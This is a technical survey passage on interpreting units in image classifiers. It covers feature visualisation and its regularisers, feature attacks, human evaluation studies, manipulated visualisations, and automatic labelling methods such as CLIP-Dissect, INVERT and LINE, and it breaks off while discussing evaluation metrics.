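*Feature Visualization* places visualisation methods on a spectrum from unregularised optimisation to searching a dataset for real images. Stronger regularisation gives more realistic pictures, but more of what they show may come from the regulariser.

**Frequency penalties** discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, either with a term in the objective or by blurring the image at every step. They remove noise, but also real edges and fine textures. If a unit responds to thin wires, a strong penalty could hide what it detects. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

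**Random transformations** shift, scale or rotate the image slightly before each step, so optimisation strengthens only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This suppresses checkerboards that depend on exact alignment with the filters, but not patterns such as eyes. The shifts and padding should also make it harder to see that a unit depends on exact position or on the image border. Upright and upside-down patterns remain distinct because the rotations are small.

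**Fourier parameterisation** describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and optimises the strength and position of each wave instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and removes the usual correlations between colours. This changes which of many good images the procedure reaches, but not which image has the highest value. The paper's pictures took 2,560 optimisation steps in this space, combined with the transformations above.

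A stricter version, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at a level typical of photographs and optimises only the phases, which determine where the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to keep the images close to natural ones. The drawback is that every result has a typical photograph's overall mix of coarse and fine detail, even if the unit responds most to something with a very different mix, such as a fine mesh that fills the frame.

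**Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce. *DEXTER* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. It keeps the generator and the classifier fixed and adjusts a text prompt so that the generated image increases the chosen units' activations. The results look realistic, but the generator may add details that the unit doesn't respond to. A prompt for "dog" will probably produce eyes, legs and a lawn even if the unit responds only to fur. The method may also fail if the unit responds to a pattern that is hard to generate from text.

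In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) object to regularisation in general because it makes it hard to separate what the network contributes from what the assumptions about how images should look contribute. One partial check is to generate the image with two quite different regularisers. A feature that appears in both images is less likely to come from either regulariser.

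### Using a diversity term

A single optimised image may show only one of the things that raise a unit. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image $a$, it computes a matrix $G_a$ from the feature maps of a layer:

$$G_{a}(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} A_p(i,j)\,A_q(i,j).$$

An entry is large when channels $p$ and $q$ are active in the same cells. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between these matrices, each written out as a vector, over all pairs of images:

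$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{G_a \cdot G_b}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert}.$$

Because $G_a$ sums over positions, moving the same pattern to another part of the image barely increases the diversity score. To raise the score, the images have to differ in which features occur together.

Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as InceptionV1, shows why a diversity term can help. The image optimised without the term contains two eyes, and its edges all curve downward, which suggests that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the term, some images have no eyes and one has upward-curving edges, so "dog fur" is a better description. This broadly fits the photographs that activate the unit, which include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble fur.

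The diversity term pushes the images to differ, which can add unrelated details. *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. So the absence of eyes from some images of the fur unit is better evidence than their presence in others would be. The term may also separate images in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, it doesn't neatly separate footballs from golf balls and tennis balls. For another unit, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which suggests the unit may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

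### Feature attacks on robust models

Units in the final layer, where global average pooling happens, have been harder to visualise than mid-network units such as the fur unit. Engstrom and colleagues quote *Feature Visualization* as saying that GoogLeNet's final-layer units "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". When they maximised the pooled units of a standard ResNet-50 without regularisation, the resulting images often looked meaningless or hardly different from the starting image.

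The same procedure worked much better on a robust ResNet-50. It produced recognisable patterns without a regulariser, and for a given unit it produced the same pattern from different starting images, including noise. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs with the highest values for that unit. This was true for both a simplified nine-class version of ImageNet and the full dataset.

Robust models are trained on deliberately altered images. For each training image, the procedure finds a small change that makes the classification as wrong as possible, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered image correctly. For the model that Singla and Feizi used, the change could have a Euclidean length of up to 3. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, that is about 0.008 per pixel value, or two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. In a network that withstands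 such changes, thousands of invisible adjustments can't greatly alter the important units, so raising a unit substantially requires a visible change.

Engstrom and colleagues altered one photograph to make its pooled values match those of another. In a standard network, they could get close without visibly changing the photograph much. In the robust network, they had to change it by far more than the distance used in training.

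*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) uses this property to resolve ambiguous heatmaps and calls the method a feature attack. It starts from a real photograph $x$ and looks for

$$x' = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x \rVert \le \rho} z_k(x').$$

Singla and Feizi use 25 steps of size 40 and set $\rho$ to 500. If $\rho$ limits Euclidean distance on pixel values from 0 to 1, it has no effect, because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. The number and size of the steps then determine how much of the photograph remains.

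The image that pointed to the wires in the earlier cougar example was a feature attack. But an attack shows what would raise the unit's activation further, which isn't always what raised it in the original photograph. In *Feature Accentuation* (2024), maximising the "school bus" score for a picture of an iguana makes parts of it look like a school bus, although the network detected nothing like one in the original. Conversely, an image that already suits a unit perfectly would barely change. The cougar example is persuasive because the heatmap had already highlighted the wires.

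It is also unclear how much feature attacks help people in practice. Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers heatmaps and feature attacks, and asked them to explain their answers. The workers used "highlighted", the study's term for the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times, and "amplified", its term for the attacks, 29 times. However, Singla and Feizi had told them to use the attacks only when the heatmaps were unclear.

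Researchers also cannot use an attack on a robust model's unit to learn about the unit with the same number in a standard model. They can still use a robust model to help find visual attributes in a dataset, and then test whether a standard model relies on them.

### Top-activating photographs

The simplest alternative to generating images is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the few with the highest $z_k$. This method needs no regulariser, and every picture is one the network might plausibly encounter.

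The main weakness of using photographs to interpret a unit is that they contain correlated features. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so nine photographs of dogs can't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or the rest of the face. Optimisation can in principle separate them, because it can produce an image of eyes without a face. *Feature Visualization* gives this as its main argument for generating images instead of relying on photographs.

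The top photographs also show only the extreme of the unit's range. A unit might reach its highest values on dogs and values 70% as high on carpets, but a page of top images would show no carpets. Sampling photographs from the whole range easily fixes this, but doing the same with generated images is much harder. An optimised image usually gives a value well above that of any photograph, so it is even less representative of the unit's ordinary behaviour.

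Singla and Feizi tested whether an interpretation of a unit's highest-ranked images also applies to images ranked somewhat lower. For each of 160 combinations of class and unit, they took the 65 images of the class with the highest values for the unit and compared the top five of these with the bottom five. In 152 cases (95%), most workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same attribute. This supports applying the interpretation to all 65 images, but they are only the top 5% of the roughly 1,300 training images in each class, and the comparison didn't include images from other classes.

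### Whether the images help people predict a unit's response

An interpretation of a unit should help someone predict its values on new images. Two studies tested for this with InceptionV1 and the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. Both used the channel objective, so they measured the mean of each feature map, although mostly in layers before the last.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants example images for a channel, either optimised images or photographs, and then two new photographs. One of the new photographs gave the channel a very high value and the other a very low one, and participants had to choose the one with the high value. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

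Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that gave the channel a high value, and covered a 90×90-pixel square in a different place on each. One square was placed to lower the channel's value as much as possible, the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy kept the higher value. To answer reliably, they needed to know which part of the photograph most affected the channel's value. The study recruited 323 crowd workers, and each saw only one type of example.

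The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Task | No examples | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | near 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine high and nine low examples | not tested | 72 | 91 |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one high example | not tested | about 65 | 73 |
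| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 60 | 67 | 66–67 |

Optimised images clearly helped in the first study, but photographs helped more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than beginners, and channels that *Feature Visualization* had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

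Photographs had an advantage in this test because the new images were also photographs from the extremes of the same channel's activation range. Participants could sometimes succeed by matching general appearance without identifying the feature. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretation aims to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't show that participants understood what caused the channel's response.

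The second study addresses this objection, because both copies show the same scene. If optimised images isolate causes better than photographs do, they should have had an advantage here, but they did not. Mixing both types of example or blurring everything except the most important patch didn't help noticeably either. The examples also helped only slightly compared with having none. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible was correct 63% of the time, only four percentage points below the result with optimised images.

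Accuracy varied widely between channels and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects, so some visualisations may still be useful despite the low average. The squares were a fixed size, which limited how precisely they could cover a feature. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that an optimised image shows what causes a unit to activate just because it is free of the correlations found in natural images.

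*Feature Accentuation* reports a slightly more favourable result for images made by altering a photograph. It applies a version of the feature attack to standard networks, using Fourier parameterisation, random crops and a penalty on distance from the original photograph in one of the network's layers. Participants had to predict a unit's response to images similar to one that activated it for an unusual reason. They were right 58.4% of the time with altered images, 55.9% with top-activating photographs and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but its listed standard errors are about five points, twice the difference between the two types of explanation, so I would treat the result as promising at most.

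### Networks altered to show misleading images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely affecting how it classifies photographs. Their first method adds a small circuit to the last layer of InceptionV1. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ gives 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced during feature visualisation. In simplified form, the new unit is

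$$A = \max(D - kE,\ 0) + \max(F - k(1-E),\ 0),$$

with $k$ a very large number. On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of the entire last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because $E$ was right 99.5% of the time. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualisations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

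The second method needs no classifier and instead relies on optimised images usually producing much higher activations than photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each channel in a middle layer of ResNet-50 that stays at zero up to the highest activation seen on natural images and dominates above it. All 512 channels then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy didn't change. The method isn't specific to one layer, so it should also work on channels just before global average pooling.

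*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) made the visualisation of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" output resemble a Dalmatian, and preserved accuracy better than a competing method did. Attacks can also change which photographs activate a channel most strongly. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) altered AlexNet so that one channel's top photographs were all replaced by goldfish, while its optimised image stayed the same. Comparing the photographs with the optimised image would have exposed this attack, but an attacker could try to change both.

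#### Unaltered networks

Deliberate manipulation is a concern mainly when someone audits a network that another party supplied. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether visualisations are reliable in an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes differ from each other. They became more similar only in the last third.

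The optimised images therefore reach a high class score largely by a different route through the network. This seriously weakens them as explanations of how the network processes photographs. It is less clear how much this matters for a pooled unit, because the test covered class scores and the similarity rises in the later layers. Some difference is also natural, since optimised images lack the ordinary backgrounds that photographs share. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but argue that activations in the middle layers should still be similar.

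They also proved that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal very little about the rest of it. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, $x$ and $x^{10}$ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, but at 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is about 0.11. We couldn't tell which function we had even from a perfect visualisation of both extremes. The theorem applies to neural networks in general, so visualisations aren't guaranteed to be informative. They may still often be informative for trained networks, and the first human study suggests that they sometimes are.

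#### Two replies

*Feature Accentuation* responds to the test of processing routes. On average, its altered photographs produced activations more similar to those of natural images from the class than the natural images' activations were to each other. However, high similarity is much easier to achieve when the method starts from a photograph and penalises distance from it. Geirhos and colleagues also describe their test as necessary but not sufficient.

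Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a more reliable method may have to abandon maximisation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does this by generating an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images. For an intermediate unit, the real images are patches of photographs with the highest mean activation. The method sorts each channel's values in the generated image and in the real ones, then reduces the squared differences between them.

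With this method, tiling the image with copies of a feature no longer improves the objective. Suppose a dog in the real patches gives an earlier channel four cells at 3.0 and 45 at 0.1. A generated image with one dog can match these values exactly, wherever the dog is. An image tiled with dogs, with 48 cells at 3.0, has a mean squared difference of about 7.5. The method also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, to keep out features that merely accompany the one of interest, such as grass behind a bird's beak.

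Görgün and colleagues report that people found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of earlier methods. But a VITAL image depends on the reference photographs, so it can reproduce correlations found in them. The relevance weights remove these correlations only to the extent that the attribution method is accurate. The image also no longer shows what maximises $z_k$. For a pooled unit, it is closer to a summary of the top-activating photographs than to an independent check on them.

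## Describing pooled units in words

Someone must still work out what a unit's optimised images and top photographs have in common, which would take a long time for all 2,048 pooled units of a ResNet-50. Automatic description avoids this work. Network Dissection, the method that most later work builds on, needs feature maps. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT work with one number per image, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) classifies them as methods for scalars.

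### Matching regions

Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection around Broden, a collection of images with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel $k$, the method records the value of every cell over the whole collection and sets a threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed. It then marks the pixels of the enlarged map that reach the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is their intersection over union:

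$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The channel's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Two regions of equal size reach this cut-off when they share only 8% of their area, but high scores are often impossible because the marked regions cover only about 0.5% of all pixels. If "sky" covers 5%, a channel whose marked regions lie entirely within the sky can score no more than about 0.005/0.05, or 0.1. The score therefore depends on how common a concept is as well as on how closely the channel follows it.

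In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units they considered interpretable, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Feucht and Bau describe a later version of the method that replaces Broden's labels with the output of a segmentation model, so it can run on unlabelled images.

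A pooled value has no region, so one solution is to label the channel using its map before pooling. But this label describes only the cells where the channel's activation is highest, which on a 7×7 grid is about one cell for every four images. A channel that responds very strongly in a few cells on wheels and weakly across whole roads could be labelled "wheel", although its pooled value is highest on empty roads. The alternative is to compare whole images.

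### CLIP-Dissect

*CLIP-Dissect* takes a network, a probe dataset without labels and a list of candidate concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP converts each image $x_i$ into a vector $I_i$ and each word $t_m$ into a vector $T_m$. The product $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$ measures how well the word fits the image. Separately, the method runs the network on the same $N$ images and lists the pooled values of unit $k$:

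$$q_k = \big(z_k(x_1), \ldots, z_k(x_N)\big).$$

The unit's label is the word whose scores across the images are most similar to $q_k$.

The measure of similarity matters a great deal. In a test on the 1,000 class outputs of ResNet-50, where the correct labels are known, ordinary cosine similarity chose the right class name for 15.9%. The default measure, SoftWPMI, chose it for 95.0%. The likely reason is that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. SoftWPMI is

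$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m, q_k) = \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + b_{i,k}\,[\,p(t_m \mid x_i) - 1\,]\big) - \lambda \log p(t_m).$$

Here $p(t_m \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word $t_m$ given image $x_i$, and $b_{i,k}$ is the degree to which the image belongs to the unit's top examples. In the paper's settings, $b_{i,k}$ falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest pooled value to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. Although $q_k$ contains a value for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, the label depends only on which 100 (0.2%) rank highest and in what order, because an image with $b_{i,k} = 0$ adds $\log 1 = 0$.

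If the word doesn't fit an image at all, the sum falls by about 6.2 for the top image and 3.5 for the 100th. With all-or-nothing membership, the penalty would have no limit, so one odd photograph could rule out a good word. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$, lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer.

The labels matched images sampled from the top 0.1% of the ranking quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label. The method's main attraction is speed. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in just under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

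### INVERT

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, treat each unit as a detector and look for the label that it detects best. Their method, INVERT, needs labels for whole images but no regions and no second model such as CLIP. Let $X_1$ be the images with concept $c$ and $X_0$ the images without it. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

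$$\mathrm{AUC}_{k,c} = \frac{1}{|X_0|\,|X_1|}\sum_{x \in X_0}\sum_{y \in X_1} \mathbf{1}\big[z_k(x) < z_k(y)\big].$$

This is the share of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher pooled value. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5.

Suppose a unit's pooled values are 0.9 and 0.4 on two photographs of dogs, 0.5 on a cat, 0.3 on a car and 0.1 on a beach. For "dog", there are 2×3 = 6 pairs of a matching and a non-matching image. The first dog's value is higher than those of all three non-dog images, and the second dog's value is higher than only those of the car and the beach, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For "dog OR cat", there are 3×2 = 6 pairs, and the matching image has the higher value in all of them, so the AUC is 1.

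INVERT searches for such combinations of labels, using AND, OR and NOT. Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, which can form billions of three-label combinations. The search therefore extends only the best few formulas at each length. It can also require a formula to cover a minimum share of the images, because the highest AUC usually belongs to a single narrow class. For unit 88 in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-18, raising this minimum gave broader labels that fitted less well.

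| Label for unit 88 | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.960 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.923 |
| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.823 |

Even an AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean that most of the unit's top images contain the labelled objects. The first label covers about 150 of the 50,000 images. On average, 4% of the other images, or about 2,000, have a higher pooled value than an image with the label. CLIP-Dissect has the opposite bias, since it considers only the top images.

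INVERT also reports a p-value for the difference between images with and without the concept. This rules out some poor labels, but the usual 5% level doesn't account for searching through many labels. If a unit were unrelated to all 1,473 labels, about 74 of them would pass by chance.

Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on outputs whose correct labels are known. On the output maps of two segmentation networks, the methods did about equally well (98.8% against 95.1% correct on one network, and 95.2% each on the other). On the scalar class outputs of a ResNet-18, INVERT identified 73.2% correctly and Network Dissection 19.2%. The masks for the ResNet-18 test came from rough bounding boxes, which may have added to the gap. Still, the result fits the expectation that comparing regions works poorly for units that output a single number instead of a map.

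### Methods that use crops, masks or experiments

Several other methods look at the regions behind a unit's value. They include MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022); FALCON, from Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues' *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (2023); WWW, from Ahn, Kim and Kim's *WWW* (2024); and Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024). By contrast, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe MAIA as an agent that combines software tools to run repeated experiments on a unit.

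| Method | Input for each unit | Cropping or masking | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 15 top images | Masks mark the active regions | A free phrase |
| FALCON | Top images, plus similar images with low values | Crops the top images | Several words |
| WWW | 40 top images and 40 top crops | Crops for narrower concepts | Words from a fixed list, with heatmaps |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Top images from a probe dataset with added crops | Crops extend the probe dataset | A free phrase |
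| MAIA | The unit's responses to images the agent selects, generates or edits | No fixed cropping step | A description based on the experiments |

MILAN uses a captioning model trained on about 60,000 human descriptions of highlighted regions, three for each of 20,000 units. For a set of regions $E$, it selects the phrase $d$ that maximizes $\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$. The second term penalizes phrases that people would use for almost any unit. MILAN can produce labels that few word lists contain, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". It also makes errors that a fixed list would avoid, like calling brass instruments noodle dishes, and it sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

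FALCON crops each top image with Grad-CAM, which for a pooled unit gives the same regions as the unit map. CLIP then searches 400 million captions for the five that best match each crop, and FALCON keeps the words that score well across the crops. It discards words that also fit a set of contrasting images. On these images the unit's value is low, but the other units have values similar to those on the top images. For a unit that responds to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats, this step removed "dog" and "white" and left "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". FALCON is limited to units with more than ten strongly activating images, about 20% of the units in the networks that Kalibhat and colleagues studied.

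WWW can give a unit several labels. Ahn and colleagues score concept $j$ by its average CLIP similarity to the top images, minus the similarity of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of":

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o=1}^{n}\big[\cos(v_o, t_j) - \cos(v_o, t_{\text{neutral}})\big].$$

The subtracted part is the same for every concept, so it can't change their order, but it changes how many concepts pass the cut-off. The supplement to *WWW* sets this cut-off at 95% of the highest score for whole images and 90% for crops. If two concepts have similarities of 0.30 and 0.29, both pass a 95% cut-off of 0.285. After subtracting 0.20, the scores are 0.10 and 0.09, and only the first passes the new cut-off of 0.095.

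Describe-and-Dissect writes captions for the images that most activate a unit and has GPT, a language model, summarise them into candidate labels. It then generates new images for each candidate and keeps the label whose images activate the unit best. One resulting label is "swimming shark".

### Objects and their usual backgrounds

Whole-image matching, like inspecting a unit's top photographs, cannot separate two things that always occur together. Suppose every photograph of a snorkeller shows blue water, and no other photograph does. The labels "snorkeller" and "blue water" then apply to the same images, so neither INVERT's AUC nor any other score based on image labels and pooled values can tell them apart. CLIP's scores for the two phrases would differ, but mostly because of how CLIP processes the images rather than how the unit responds to them.

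In the early layers of a ResNet-152, *CLIP-Dissect* labelled one channel "underwater" that probably responds to blue, and another "zebra" that probably responds to stripes. It also missed a channel that responds to white backgrounds. These tests used the maximum of each map instead of the mean, but the errors have the same cause. Human annotators, who could see the active regions, also called the blue channel "underwater".

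Cropping by the unit map can help when the object and its background occupy different cells. If the active cells lie over the water, the crops will show water without a snorkeller. Cropping doesn't help when the two candidates are in the same place, such as a zebra and its stripes, because a crop of the stripes still looks like a zebra.

A crop can also remove context that the unit's activation depends on. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* shows a unit that is active over grass near animals but not over grass without them. A tight crop would show only grass, and a captioning model would describe it as grass, even though the animals were within the cell's receptive field.

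When two things appear together in the images used to describe a pooled unit, adding images that show them separately often works better than cropping. For example, adding photographs of empty blue water and of snorkellers in a swimming-pool hall would give "snorkeller" and "blue water" different AUCs. FALCON's contrasting images serve a similar purpose, but they can only separate things that already appear separately somewhere in the probe dataset.

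### Which methods lead now

Two methods from 2026 have the best reported results on units just before the linear head. SIEVE, by Ji and colleagues, first sets aside units without a distinct response, which are those whose 99th-percentile value isn't well above their median. For each remaining unit, it takes the top 20 images, crops them by the unit map and clusters the crops by appearance. CLIP then picks two concepts for each cluster, and SIEVE discards any concept whose generated images don't activate the unit.

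LINE (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit by proposing concepts and testing them on generated images, without using crops or CLIP. It starts with the names of the five ImageNet classes that gave the unit its highest mean values and five more chosen at random. Given these names and their scores, a language model proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean value on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns whichever concept scored highest overall. For one unit, it moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting", which scored higher than the summary, "table-based exercise".

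Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods on 100 pooled units from each of several networks. The table shows their results for two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, a collection of scenes. The AUC is from the CoSy benchmark and measures how well a unit distinguishes between ordinary photographs and images generated from its label. The correlation, taken over a whole dataset, is between the unit's value for an image and the score SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, gives the match between that image and the label.

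| Measure and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUC, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correlation, ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| Correlation, Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |

LINE has the highest AUC on both networks, but Describe-and-Dissect has the better correlation on the network trained on scenes. LINE had an advantage in the AUC test because it used the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The correlations are all tiny, partly because most photographs in the dataset have nothing to do with any given label. Even a correlation of 0.081 means that the label's match scores account for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's value.

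Ji and colleagues measured how often images generated from a label strongly activated the unit it described in a ResNet-50. The rate was 86.3% for SIEVE, 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect and 50.2% for WWW. This test favors SIEVE, which discards labels that fail this kind of check. On the network's class outputs, where the correct names are known, SIEVE's labels were only slightly closer to them than CLIP-Dissect's. Neither 2026 paper compares SIEVE with LINE, so the two methods can't be ranked. LINE has stronger evidence for pooled units because its lead over older methods appears on several networks and partly holds on a test without generated images.

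The two groups also disagree about cropping. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame it for the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect, arguing that crops are often uninterpretable and lead to vague labels like "various perched creatures". SIEVE uses crops and does well, but in Ji and colleagues' test, CLIP-Dissect, which uses whole images, scored higher than all the earlier methods that crop. These methods differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of cropping.

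### The probe dataset and the list of concepts

A unit's label is the concept that matches it best among those tested on a given set of images, so changing the concepts or the images can change the label. Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's validation photographs to label unit 154 in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-18, and obtained "African chameleon". They then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, treating each group as a separate concept. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This unit has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so someone relying on the first label might have concluded that the network uses chameleon features to recognise cartons. The researchers knew to add watermarks because earlier work had found that ImageNet classifiers respond to them.

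The effect of the probe dataset is easy to measure on class outputs. With the 1,000 class names as the concept list, *CLIP-Dissect* correctly labelled 95.0% of ResNet-50's outputs using ImageNet's validation photographs, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100. Although CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, the method found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird outputs. It identified two heron outputs from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, because CLIP can register a partial resemblance. INVERT could not have done this, because it can't compute an AUC for a concept with no images.

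The concept list matters just as much. The average similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the correct class names was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. For a pooled unit, nobody knows in advance which words the list should contain. If the list lacks the right concept, Network Dissection may leave the unit without a label, as Bau and colleagues point out, while CLIP-Dissect returns the nearest available word unless the user sets a minimum score.

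Methods that write their own labels reduce this problem. In LINE's tests, 25% of units ended up with a label that the language model had proposed instead of an ImageNet class name. But the starting list still influences the search. One unit in a robust ResNet-50 responds to graduation attire. None of the class names LINE started from were related to that feature, and LINE never found a good description.

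## Testing whether a description is right

Most labelling methods return the best match they find, even when that match is poor, so a description needs a separate test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that a good description should identify which images do and do not give the unit a high value. Testing this means checking both whether the concept is present when the unit is active and whether the unit is active when the concept is present.

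### Recall and precision of a description

Answering these questions with numbers requires a rule for when a unit counts as active, such as a pooled value among its top 1%. Oikarinen and colleagues call the answer to the first question recall and the answer to the second precision:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{all active images}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active images with the concept}}{\text{all images with the concept}}.$$

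These definitions treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. If we treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead, the two fractions swap names. Zhou and colleagues used the reversed names in 2015, so it helps to check each paper's definitions before comparing figures.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a unit that responds only to pets. The probe dataset has six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three. The table also gives the intersection over union (IoU), which here is the number of images that both activate the unit and have the concept, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

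| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A test that measures only recall accepts descriptions that are too broad. It can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every active image shows an animal. Descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dog" or "cat", pass if the test measures only precision, because the unit is active on every dog and every cat.

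Most studies with human raters measure something close to recall. They show people a unit's top images and ask whether the description fits, so nobody has to label the thousands of images on which the unit is inactive. But when Bau and colleagues' raters accepted a label, they confirmed only that it fit the top images. For the pets unit, they could have accepted "animal" just as readily.

### Why some scores fail on rare concepts

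Many published tests combine the two questions into one score, and it's often hard to see how much weight each question gets. To make the scores comparable, Oikarinen and colleagues built NeuronEval, a framework that describes each test as a comparison between two lists of numbers. One list gives the unit's value on every image, and the other gives the concept's presence in every image. They fitted tests from 19 studies into this form and examined 18 measures of how well the two lists match.

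They then checked whether each measure's score falls when a description gets worse. The missing-labels test deletes the correct concept's label from a random half of the images that have it, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random other images until twice as many have it, to imitate a description that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. The tests used real units from vision and language models as well as simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

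Five measures passed. Two of them are IoU and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

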